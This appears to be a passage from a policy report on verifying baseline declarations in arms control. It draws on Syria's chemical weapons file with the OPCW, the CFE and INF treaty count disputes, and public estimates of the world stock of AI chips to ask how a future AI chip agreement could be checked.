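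Russia has since supported parts of the process. In November 2025 one of its deputy ministers welcomed the move towards normal treatment of the Syrian file, according to TASS, and in July 2026 Russia was pleased that the Executive Council had restored Syria's rights by consensus. It still objects to an October 2025 decision that allows Syria, in exceptional cases, to destroy chemical weapons quickly where inspectors find them, because it fears a precedent for bypassing the Convention. The decision requires verification and the preservation of evidence, but making a dangerous item safe at once is in tension with keeping it as evidence of how much more there was.

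### A new government that did not know what it owned

The government that took power in December 2024 inherited the old government's obligations and a declaration it had not written. Its officials mostly did not know what the country held, and many of the people who did had fled, were in hiding or faced arrest. The new government and the OPCW therefore had to search together.

Inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025, and in June the OPCW moved the DAT's work into a new Office of Special Missions. The OPCW's information suggested that more than 100 locations might have been involved in chemical weapons work, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. Three samples that inspectors took from one site in April 2025 contained indicators of nerve agents. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought Syria might have to add at least four of them to its declaration.

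Besides giving inspectors access, the Syrian government handed over 34 sealed cardboard boxes of documents on 15 January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, on 4 March. The OPCW scanned the documents in those three boxes and returned them. Inspectors also held several rounds of interviews with former chemical weapons experts.

War slowed the search. After Assad fell, Israel bombed sites linked to chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, as saying that the aim was to keep the weapons from radicals. That was a reasonable fear, but an air strike, like Iraq's undocumented destruction of weapons in 1991, can remove both a weapon and the proof that it existed. On 16 July 2025, Israeli strikes on Damascus hit a building where OPCW staff had met Syrian officials and landed near the hotel the staff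 used, which forced the OPCW to postpone its next visit. Inspectors left again on 17 March 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran, and resumed their visits after security improved.

In late January 2026, inspectors visited a location near Aleppo to look for undeclared parts of the programme. Syria's new government then told the OPCW that its army was investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from the site. It sent preliminary findings the following month, and in May the OPCW was still waiting for the rest. Syria reported the loss itself, a large change from the Assad years, but inspectors still cannot say what was in the cylinders or who has them.

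### The finds of May 2026

At the beginning of May 2026 the OPCW sent a team to several undeclared locations in central Syria and the northern coastal region that it considered high priorities. Later that month it reported that the team had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, related equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The American delegate later identified the bombs as M4000s, similar to the weapon that delivered sarin to the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Inspectors had been asking Assad's government about these kinds of weapon for years. The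 finds do not prove that Syria already had these particular munitions in 2013, since it might have built some of them later.

Syrian officials have given larger and more specific figures than the OPCW. Their figures may be right, but the OPCW has not confirmed all of them, and some measure different things from the OPCW's figures.

| | OPCW | Syrian officials |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | More than 20 locations by late May 2026 | 32 visits by early June 2026 |
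| Documents | 37 boxes by March 2026, and thousands of pages found in May | More than 60,000 pages by early June, over 100,000 by October |
| Munitions found in May | "Dozens" | More than 70 bombs and rockets |
| Other finds in May | Chemicals and equipment, under analysis | Ingredients for sarin, hexamine, and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals |

The figures for visits don't conflict, because inspectors may go to one location several times. Nor do the figures for documents, since a box can hold thousands of pages and Syria kept sending more. Syria's description of the chemicals is the most significant claim. Hexamine has ordinary industrial uses, but Syria's programme used it to make sarin, so a store of it next to sarin ingredients and mixing equipment would suggest sarin production. The OPCW's May report did not name the chemicals, but Syria later declared one used to make nerve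 agents.

### The June amendments and the return of Syria's rights

In June, Syria added the weapons that had been found to its declaration through three amendments. They covered one more production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions, and two facilities where Syria was storing the finds. This brings the number of declared production facilities to 28. If SNHR's count is right and Syria made no other amendments between that count and June, these three brought the number of amendments to 23.

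In August an OPCW team found that the stock in storage matched the new declaration. The team then verified that Syria had irreversibly destroyed 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria the OPCW had confirmed since 2014. The Convention places unfilled munitions in Category 3, separate from filled weapons and the most dangerous chemicals. Destroying the bombs removed a means of delivering nerve agent, but did not eliminate any of the agent that might once have filled them.

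The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, before the bombs were destroyed. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all three measures demanded in 2020 first. In November 2025, however, the member states allowed the Council to restore the rights in the light of "any progress made". In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had not completed any of the three measures. Defence24 calls the July decision political recognition of progress and says it did not certify disarmament.

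Keeping the penalty would have punished a government for omissions that it had inherited and was helping to correct, though the change can be criticised for giving up the penalty before Syria had met its terms. If full rights had required a complete declaration, Syria might have waited many years for them, however well it behaved. A state has a better reason to report a new find if it loses nothing by doing so, and this also bears on how an agreement should treat corrections to a declaration of AI chips.

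### What opened the file

The OPCW had to keep asking, and someone in Damascus had to let inspectors look, before the hidden munitions came to light.

Under Assad, the inspectors' questions led to some 20 amendments and resolved a few issues, but did not lead them to the stores they found in 2026. The questions did keep the case open. In 2014 Syria could show that everything it had declared was gone or going, and several governments would have been content to move on. But the inspectors had recorded each contradiction and reported it every month, so nobody could treat the destruction of the declared stock as proof that there was nothing else. The new government also inherited a list of specific questions, and the inspectors' organisation had samples, interviews and 12 years of earlier answers to compare with any new finds.

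The change of government gave inspectors access they had sought for a decade. Within 18 months they had entered undeclared sites, received thousands of pages of records and spoken to former staff. The fall of a government does not always bring the same result, since searchers in Iraq found no stockpile after 2003.

Syria's current government is willing to cooperate, but its foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, told reporters in October 2026 that land mines, damaged sites, and records that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed were delaying the work, Arab News reported. Syria also held 18 suspects, including senior officers. Trials matter to the victims and may bring out evidence, but former staff who fear prosecution have a reason to tell inspectors less.

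### The position in November 2026

On 24 November Sabrina Dallafior, who had become the OPCW's Director-General that summer, told the member states that the Secretariat had made significant progress in Syria, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). She said that in early November inspectors had identified more equipment that they believed was connected with making or using chemical weapons. The OPCW aimed to return the Syrian file to normal handling and was working with the government on plans to do so.

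Syria wants a joint timetable for the remaining inspections and an end to the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy*. China also wants a quick conclusion, so that Syria can spend its resources on reconstruction. But in September, delegates to the Security Council still counted 19 open issues, and inspectors had visited only a fraction of the suspected locations.

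Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, has said he does not believe Syria will ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration". If he is right, the member states will have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept, much as the IAEA did when it judged South Africa's declaration against imperfect records. They may also have to decide how long to pay for the search. In September the American delegate told the Security Council that a trust fund covered the expected costs of the Syrian missions for 2026 and 2027. A month later Dallafior warned that late payment of annual dues, above all by the United States, might force the OPCW to cut core activities, including its deployments to Syria (Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

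## Europe, 1990: counting tanks and missiles already in the field

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters already in service. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty is the closest of the five cases to AI chips, because it covered about 200,000 items, of many models, that their owners could move or reassign. The Soviet Union moved some of its equipment and reassigned some before the signing, and the signatories took seven months to agree on how much of it still counted.

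### What the states declared

On 18 November, delegates at the Hofburg Palace in Vienna exchanged books listing each state's units and their equipment, according to the official history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that later sent inspectors to check the figures. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts the history online. The 22 states declared a total of 201,005 items of equipment, including 71,645 held by the Soviet Union.

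The treaty applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters there. The states had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to meet these limits.

Negotiators tried to leave little room for argument about what counted. A battle tank, for example, must have a gun of at least 75 millimetres and weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and a protocol listed the existing types by name. Article III of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 1990) counts every item in the area that meets a definition, with seven exceptions. These include items still in production, in historical collections or awaiting export, and armoured vehicles that belong to internal security forces,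 but none of the seven mentions the navy.

### Equipment moved east before the signing

The treaty fixed what each side could keep, so the declaration determined how much each had to give up. The Soviet Union accepted a limit of 13,150 tanks. It held 41,580 in the area in July 1988, which would have required it to destroy or convert 28,430. In November 1990 it declared 20,694, so it had to destroy or convert 7,544.

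The other categories of ground equipment had shrunk in the same way, according to Soviet figures that FAS reproduces:

| Soviet holdings west of the Urals | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 | Fall since 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 50% |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 67% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 49% |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 | 55% |

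More than 11,000 of these items disappeared from the figures between August and the signing.

American officials first told President Bush that the Soviet declaration was 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had been withdrawing from Central and Eastern Europe for two years. They said that since 1989 it had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to divisions in Asia or depots beyond the Urals. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, had listed the movements in a letter to the US secretary of state, James Baker, five weeks before the exchange of declarations. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the gap to between 2,000 and 3,000 items, and this part of the dispute faded.

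Some American critics, whose argument FAS also hosts, wanted the treaty to use US intelligence estimates as the baseline instead of the Soviet declaration. That would have almost doubled the amount of equipment the Soviet Union had to destroy or convert. But those estimates had just changed by a factor of at least six, and the Soviet Union could not check them.

The transfers were legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. US Senate papers in FAS's *The CFE Treaty* attribute them partly to cuts Moscow had decided on alone, partly to its agreements to leave Eastern Europe, and partly to the Soviet military's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. Lowenthal's *The CFE Treaty* (1992), a briefing for Congress, puts the total at about 57,000 items. It notes that the United States had also moved equipment out of the area, including 700 tanks for Egypt and more than 600 for US forces in the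 Gulf, though it promised to count the Gulf transfers towards what it had to destroy.

Moving a tank beyond the Urals served part of the treaty's purpose, since the tank could no longer take part in a surprise attack on Germany. But the army could bring it back, and inspectors had no right to look for it there. A state that expected an agreement on AI chips could likewise move its chips outside the covered area before the count, so the counting date would matter.

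The transfers also reduced the number of inspections the Soviet Union had to accept. The treaty based each state's quota on its declared "objects of verification", meaning units, depots, airfields and similar places that held limited equipment, so a state that declared fewer objects faced fewer inspections. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Washington had expected more than 1,900 of these in the Soviet Union, and that a Soviet ambassador had spoken of 1,600 in October. The declaration listed fewer than 1,000. Soviet diplomats explained that many support units had given up all their limited equipment. At the first inspection period's rate of 20 per cent, 1,900 objects would have meant 380 inspections and 1,000 would have meant 200.

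In June 1991 Moscow pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 7,000 pieces of artillery and 1,500 armoured vehicles east of the Urals by the end of 1995. This was about a quarter of the equipment it had moved there. The pledge was political, and other states could verify it only by satellite. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told them that Russia could not afford to finish on time and that weather and lack of maintenance had already made the equipment useless. In 1996, according to FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, the members accepted a new deadline of 2000 and an offer to let experts examine the vehicles before they were scrapped.

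### Divisions reassigned to the navy

The second dispute involved less equipment but did more damage, because this equipment had never left the area. Before the signing, the Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and a new coastal defence force, and had assigned armoured personnel carriers to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Moscow left all this equipment out of its totals.

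| Holder | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 |

These 5,439 items equalled about 8.5 per cent of the ground equipment the Soviet Union had declared. The Soviet Union had also left out 18 light armoured vehicles that belonged to civil defence, without explaining why.

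Soviet officials argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces, and that the rocket forces used their vehicles for internal security, which Article III exempted. The first argument had some basis, since the negotiating mandate excluded naval forces. The signatories had also agreed in a separate declaration to exempt up to 400 land-based Soviet naval aircraft from the limits. But the need for that declaration suggests that naval equipment on land would otherwise have counted. The United States held that Article III covered every tank in the area, whoever it belonged to. Otherwise any army could have escaped the limits by renaming a division.

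States had 90 days to correct their data. In February 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count some equipment held by a paramilitary organisation and by internal security forces, but it still would not count equipment held by the navy or the rocket forces. Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate. When the new Soviet foreign minister asked Baker to reconsider in March, Baker replied, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules."

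### The settlement of June 1991

General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, brought a compromise to Washington in May. On 14 June the signatories met in Vienna and approved it. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) contains the main terms:

- The naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their equipment but not add to it.
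- The Soviet Union would cut an equal number of items elsewhere, so that its total, including the naval units, stayed within the treaty's limits.
- The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits.
- All other land-based equipment in the area would count, "irrespective of assignment".

Half of the 933 additional tanks to be cut had to come from west of the Urals. American lawyers pointed out that this came to 466.5 tanks. The Soviet negotiators said it was absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

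According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments of the Union*, an official American commentary, the two governments could settle only if neither had to give up its reading of Article III. The statement therefore refers to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which leaves open whether the treaty limited it. The Soviet Union took on the obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty", but they were legally binding. The other 21 states accepted them in identical statements.

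Moscow was allowed to keep some of what it had left out. It met 753 of the 1,725 cuts in armoured vehicles by converting troop carriers into a type the treaty did not limit. The conversion consisted of taking the seats out of one side and welding in ammunition racks. The exemption for the rocket forces was easier to defend, because the troops who used those carriers guarded Soviet nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about the security of the weapons if the country became unstable.

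The United States had more leverage before ratification than after. The treaty's own forum for disputes, the Joint Consultative Group, worked by consensus and could not enforce anything, but until ratification Bush could hold back the whole agreement. He submitted it to the Senate on 9 July, less than four weeks after the Vienna meeting. In December he still reported to Congress that the under-reporting had been a violation.

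### Four months of baseline inspections

The treaty took effect provisionally on 17 July 1992. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, the treaty had 29 members, and the figures from the signing were 20 months old. Members exchanged new figures in August, and inspectors had the right to check them for 120 days before large-scale destruction of weapons began.

There were too many sites to visit in the time allowed, so each state had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of its declared objects of verification. The inspecting state chose which ones, and the host could not refuse. The inspecting state gave 36 hours' notice that its team would enter the country, and the team named the site between one and 16 hours after it arrived. FAS reports that NATO members divided 251 inspections among themselves and scheduled them in three-day blocks, so that two teams would not arrive at the same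 place at once.

A sample of this size gave a reasonable chance of finding false figures. If a state had declared 100 units and five had false figures, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 68 per cent. If only one unit had false figures, the probability would be 20 per cent. Inspectors could improve their chances by using intelligence to choose where to go. The treaty also provided for challenge inspections of undeclared places, covering any area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse these, but then had to give assurances that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty.

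American teams carried out 44 of the 45 inspections allotted to them. The main problem was access. Negotiators had defined a declared site as a whole military installation, which might house several regiments. In the August data, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus instead drew a separate site around each regiment. One boundary ran through a dormitory. Inspectors now had to name the regiment when they entered the country instead of at the gate. This gave the regiment six to nine hours' warning instead of about one, during which soldiers could move tanks across the road into a different site.

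American inspectors formally recorded this problem eight times, according to FAS's *Declared Site Access*. Russian diplomats promised to correct the site diagrams, but the next American teams still received the old ones because the orders had not reached the regiments. Russia changed its data in December, after the baseline period had ended, but Ukraine and Belarus did not change theirs.

The only American challenge inspection went to Urechye in Belarus, which had a large tank store missing from the 1990 declaration. Belarus let the team in within hours and said it was about to declare the store in its August data. Two declared units shared the installation, so inspectors checking only those units might have passed close to the store without the right to enter it.

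Russian inspectors also objected to American figures. They thought ambulances built on the M-113 armoured personnel carrier should count, because soldiers could quickly remove the medical fittings. The treaty explicitly exempted armoured ambulances, so the American count followed the rules, but the objection was reasonable on military grounds. The dispute was still open when the baseline period ended.

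The inspections could not produce an exact total, and Lowenthal thought that no system could have for this much equipment. At ordinary sites, inspectors had the right to confirm the number, type and model of what they saw. They recorded serial numbers for vehicles awaiting destruction, such as 100 at a plant in Wünsdorf, Germany. Without such a record for tanks in service, it would have been hard to tell whether a regiment had lent tanks to another that inspectors visited later. The British government was nevertheless satisfied in December 1992 that members had properly implemented the treaty so far (UK Parliament, 1992). By the time members had destroyed or converted about 50,000 items, inspectors had made more than 2,500 visits, with disputes in fewer than 50, according to FAS.

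### The INF treaty and the SS-23 missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union had already tried a short period of intensive inspection in 1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They eventually eliminated 2,692 missiles, a little over one per cent of the number of items in the CFE declarations, so there was no need to sample. Beginning in July 1988, inspectors had 60 days to visit the missile bases and support facilities on the other side's list. The total ban also made later checks simpler, because any missile found after the deadline was a violation, while a CFE inspector who found a tank had to work out whether it put the country over its limit. Harahan (2019) records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles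 in May 1991.

Even so, some missiles of a banned type were missing from the lists. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-23s, which were short-range ballistic missiles. When the Warsaw Pact collapsed, it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had SS-23s, which the United States apparently had not known about. American intelligence had watched these countries closely for decades, and East German records opened during unification revealed errors in its other estimates too.

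The INF treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, so a list of Soviet missiles could be complete while an ally held missiles of the same type. The East European governments decided for themselves what to do with their short-range missiles. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how they destroyed them between 1991 and 2002, without verification by INF inspectors. A chip agreement between two governments would similarly leave out any chips that one of them had already passed to a third country.

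## AI chips already made: estimating the stock from production and sales

A few companies make nearly all the world's AI chips, and they keep records of what they produce and sell. Inspectors could use those records to test a first declaration of chips, as the IAEA used plant records to test South Africa's declaration of enriched uranium. For one country, the account is:

chips on hand = chips made − chips scrapped or failed + chips brought in − chips sent out

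If a state declares fewer chips than this sum, either it has left some out or one of the records is wrong. Worldwide, transfers cancel out, because every chip that leaves one country arrives in another. But if a country makes no AI chips, its whole stock comes from transfers.

### Who holds the records

A chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the pieces of silicon, called dies. TSMC also packages the dies together with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come mostly from South Korea. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, which a cloud company installs in a data centre. Each company invoices the next, so the same chip should appear in several companies' accounts.

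| Term in the account | Who holds the records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Designers, foundries, memory makers | Most designers do not publish the number of units |
| Chips scrapped or failed | Cloud companies and other owners | No public totals |
| Chips brought in or sent out | Exporters, importers, customs agencies | Chips often travel inside servers, and smugglers falsify the papers |
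| Chips on hand | Cloud companies and other owners | This is the figure a state would declare, so it needs an outside check |

### The world stock in H100-equivalents

The most detailed public estimates are in *AI Chip Sales*, an open database by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. To add up chips of different power, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China under US export rules, counts as 0.15.

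A chip's value in H100 equivalents depends on the type of arithmetic used for the comparison. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 of an H100 on the 8-bit figure that Epoch AI uses, but as about 0.35 on the 16-bit figure in other reports. A declaration would therefore have to list chips by model and number, and the agreement would have to specify the conversion formula.

By the end of 2025, the companies in the database had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than 10 million of them that year. Voronoi's graphic *Ranked* uses the same unit and gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025. The last column of this table summarises how Epoch AI estimates each company's sales.

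| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, October to December 2025 | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% | Reported revenue divided by estimated prices |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | Revenue of its supplier, Broadcom, divided by estimated prices |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | Partly disclosed revenue divided by estimated prices |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | A total announced by the company |
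| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | Analysts' estimates of units |

These shipments total 4.5 million. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million H100-equivalents, and cumulative sales would pass 50 million by the end of the year. Estimates for individual companies fit this projection. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a summary of its latest findings, puts shipments of Google's chips at 2 million in the third quarter.

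The total leaves out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though most are probably weak. Epoch AI thinks all the missing designers together account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The total also excludes gaming processors, some of which can run small AI models, so an agreement would need to specify whether they count.

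The number of chips sold can differ from both the number made and the number in use. Cambricon reported making 127,673 units of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436, which suggests that about 10,000 went into its warehouses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, of an estimated 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. An agreement that counted only working chips could therefore miss 4 to 8 million still in storage or unfinished data centres. The CFE treaty exempted tanks still in production or awaiting export, but a similar exemption for chips would cover a much larger share of the stock.

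### How wrong the estimates can be

Most of the database's 90 per cent confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of one million chips would typically have a range of about 670,000 to 1.5 million. On three occasions, better information has shown how the method performs or where it is weak.

Nvidia is the best documented chip company. Epoch AI takes the revenue Nvidia reports from AI computing, divides it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its average price. The result depends heavily on that price. About $126 billion of revenue from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, implies 5 million chips at $25,000 each but 4.2 million at $30,000. Epoch estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Nvidia's chief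 executive, Jensen Huang, had already announced 4 million and 3 million, so the estimate was about 7 per cent above his figure for Hopper and 15 per cent below his figure for Blackwell. Epoch had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of his figures, so the closer match for Hopper is not an independent test. The two differences nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but not in total computing power, because a Blackwell is much more powerful than a Hopper.

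Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia had counted the two dies in each chip separately, so Epoch AI halved the number. If a treaty did not define a chip, two honest officials could declare totals for the same warehouse that differed by a factor of two.

Google does not disclose how many of its own chips, TPUs, it has bought, so the estimate starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reported almost exactly $20 billion in AI semiconductor revenue in 2025. About 65 per cent of that came from custom chips, and Google probably accounted for about $12 billion. The price per chip is the estimated cost of its parts plus Broadcom's estimated profit. This gives about $12,000 for the TPUv7, but one semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. A billion dollars would buy about 83,000 TPUv7s at the higher price and 125,000 at the lower.

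The largest known error concerned Amazon. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and noted in its sales table that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million. On 5 February Amazon reported 1.4 million in an earnings release. The difference of 1.1 million chips equals about 730,000 H100-equivalents, and correcting it lowered the estimated world total by nearly 4 per cent.

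If the errors in the estimates for different companies are independent, they partly cancel, so the world total is probably more accurate than most of the company estimates. An inspector checking one country's declaration would not have that advantage, because a single company may hold much of that country's stock.

### Which countries and companies have them

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI derives these shares from customs records and data on domestic production. If the same shares apply to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 14 million would be in the United States and 2 million in China.

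Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, another summary page, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. Google had the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta had about 2.3 million. An inspector with access to the asset registers of these five American companies could therefore account for more than two-thirds of the world's stock. The remaining 29 per cent is almost 6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners.

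A count of chips by territory would differ from a count by owner, since American cloud companies also run data centres abroad. If each state declared only the chips on its own soil, an American company's chips in a country outside the agreement would go undeclared. Declaring chips by owner would include them, but inspectors would need access to the countries where they are.

### Huawei and the Chinese stock

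China's domestic output is small compared with Nvidia's, but outsiders know much less about it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on China's AI computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. It does not publish unit sales, so Epoch AI combines figures from analysts, the press and the US government. The two main models in 2025 were the 910B, which counts as about 0.35 of an H100, and the 910C, about 0.77. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, two research firms, disagreed about the mix of the two, and the US Commerce Department gave a much lower total.

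| Estimate of Huawei's 2025 output | 910B | 910C | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

The first three conversions apply Epoch AI's ratios to the other estimates. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. It also runs the export controls, so a low figure supports its case that they work. Epoch AI prefers the SemiAnalysis figures because they are more detailed, and gives a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents for the year. Bernstein's figures fall below that interval. In the sales table, Epoch AI splits Huawei's 2024 output evenly across the four quarters and calls its own intervals for the number of chips "relatively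 unprincipled".

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* called 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate, but that number is now Epoch AI's best estimate. Both organisations conclude that Huawei's 2026 production is about 4 per cent of Nvidia's or less, measured in computing power, so their disagreement hardly affects the comparison. It would matter far more in a Chinese declaration, because Huawei's chips are a large part of the total.

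For 2026 Epoch AI used a method closer to what an inspector would need. It worked out how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source and how many chips that memory would support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory of a more common, slower type |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
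| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects the same number of chips. About a third of them would contain foreign memory, whose makers should know how much they sold and to whom. A teardown of the 910C also found dies from TSMC. These foreign parts give outsiders some way to check Huawei's past output. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026 and depend more on SMIC, China's main foundry, and the memory maker CXMT, so the evidence held abroad would cover a shrinking share of production.

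Huawei, SMIC and CXMT hold the records that could settle the question, and all three are in the country that would be making the declaration. Cambricon, also a Chinese company, is more open. It is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, and its annual report gives the number of units made and sold. From these figures, Epoch AI calculates that it sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2025, equivalent to only about 29,000 H100s.

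Nvidia's financial records cover another part of the Chinese stock. The quarterly entries in the Epoch AI table add up to about 1.2 million chips of the models Nvidia made for China between late 2022 and the end of 2024. Because most were H20s, they equal only 300,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 adds about 710,000 H100-equivalents. Together, these two sources account for about half of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2025. Much of the rest is smuggled chips, which neither Nvidia nor customs agencies record accurately.

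### Reconstructing output from wafers, packaging and memory

Three steps in chip production are concentrated in so few companies that they provide a check on the designers' sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks them from the start of 2024: TSMC's most advanced wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies), TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The data set estimates how much of each the leading designers used and compares this with industry estimates of supply. If Nvidia had sold far more chips than its revenue suggested, suppliers would have had to provide the extra wafers, packaging and memory.

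The number of wafers processed does not by itself show how many chips were made, because some of the dies on each wafer are faulty. Suppose that a wafer has room for 60 dies and that inspectors know a foundry processed 10,000 wafers. The foundry made 420,000 good dies if 70 per cent of them worked, or 480,000 if 80 per cent did. A Blackwell chip contains two dies, so that is enough for 210,000 or 240,000 chips. If the true rate was 80 per cent, a state could hide 30,000 chips by reporting 70 per cent, much as South Africa could in theory have hidden uranium by overstating what was left in its tails.

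Counting memory stacks can close this gap. Each Blackwell has eight stacks of HBM, so 210,000 chips need 1.68 million stacks and 240,000 need 1.92 million. To hide the 30,000 chips, the foundry would have to misreport its faulty dies, and the memory makers would have to omit 240,000 stacks from their records. The designer and the server builders would need matching omissions in theirs.

Production records could show with some confidence how many chips exist, but they would show much less about who has them, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server builders, which assemble machines for many customers. One 2023 article estimated that complete servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only 20 per cent of its data centre revenue.

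The components data do not cover chips sold before 2024. The sales table covers Nvidia from 2022 and Google from late 2022, but the other designers only from 2024. The table's omissions are modest because Nvidia dominated the early market and the stock has grown quickly since.

### Failures and service life

The least documented part of the estimate is the number of chips that owners have scrapped. Epoch AI thinks chips typically last three to six years but calls their exact lifetime controversial. It does not subtract retired or failed chips from its totals and gives no failure rate. Owners would know how many chips have failed, since they replace the broken ones.

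Retirements have so far had little effect on the total because sales have grown so quickly. If chips last three years, those bought before 2023 would have left service by the end of 2025. They amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4 per cent of the 20 million sold, according to the quarterly entries in Epoch AI's table. Even if owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the total would fall by only 8 per cent. But that 8 per cent is about 3.2 million individual chips, mostly weaker models, and inspectors counting units would have to account for every one.

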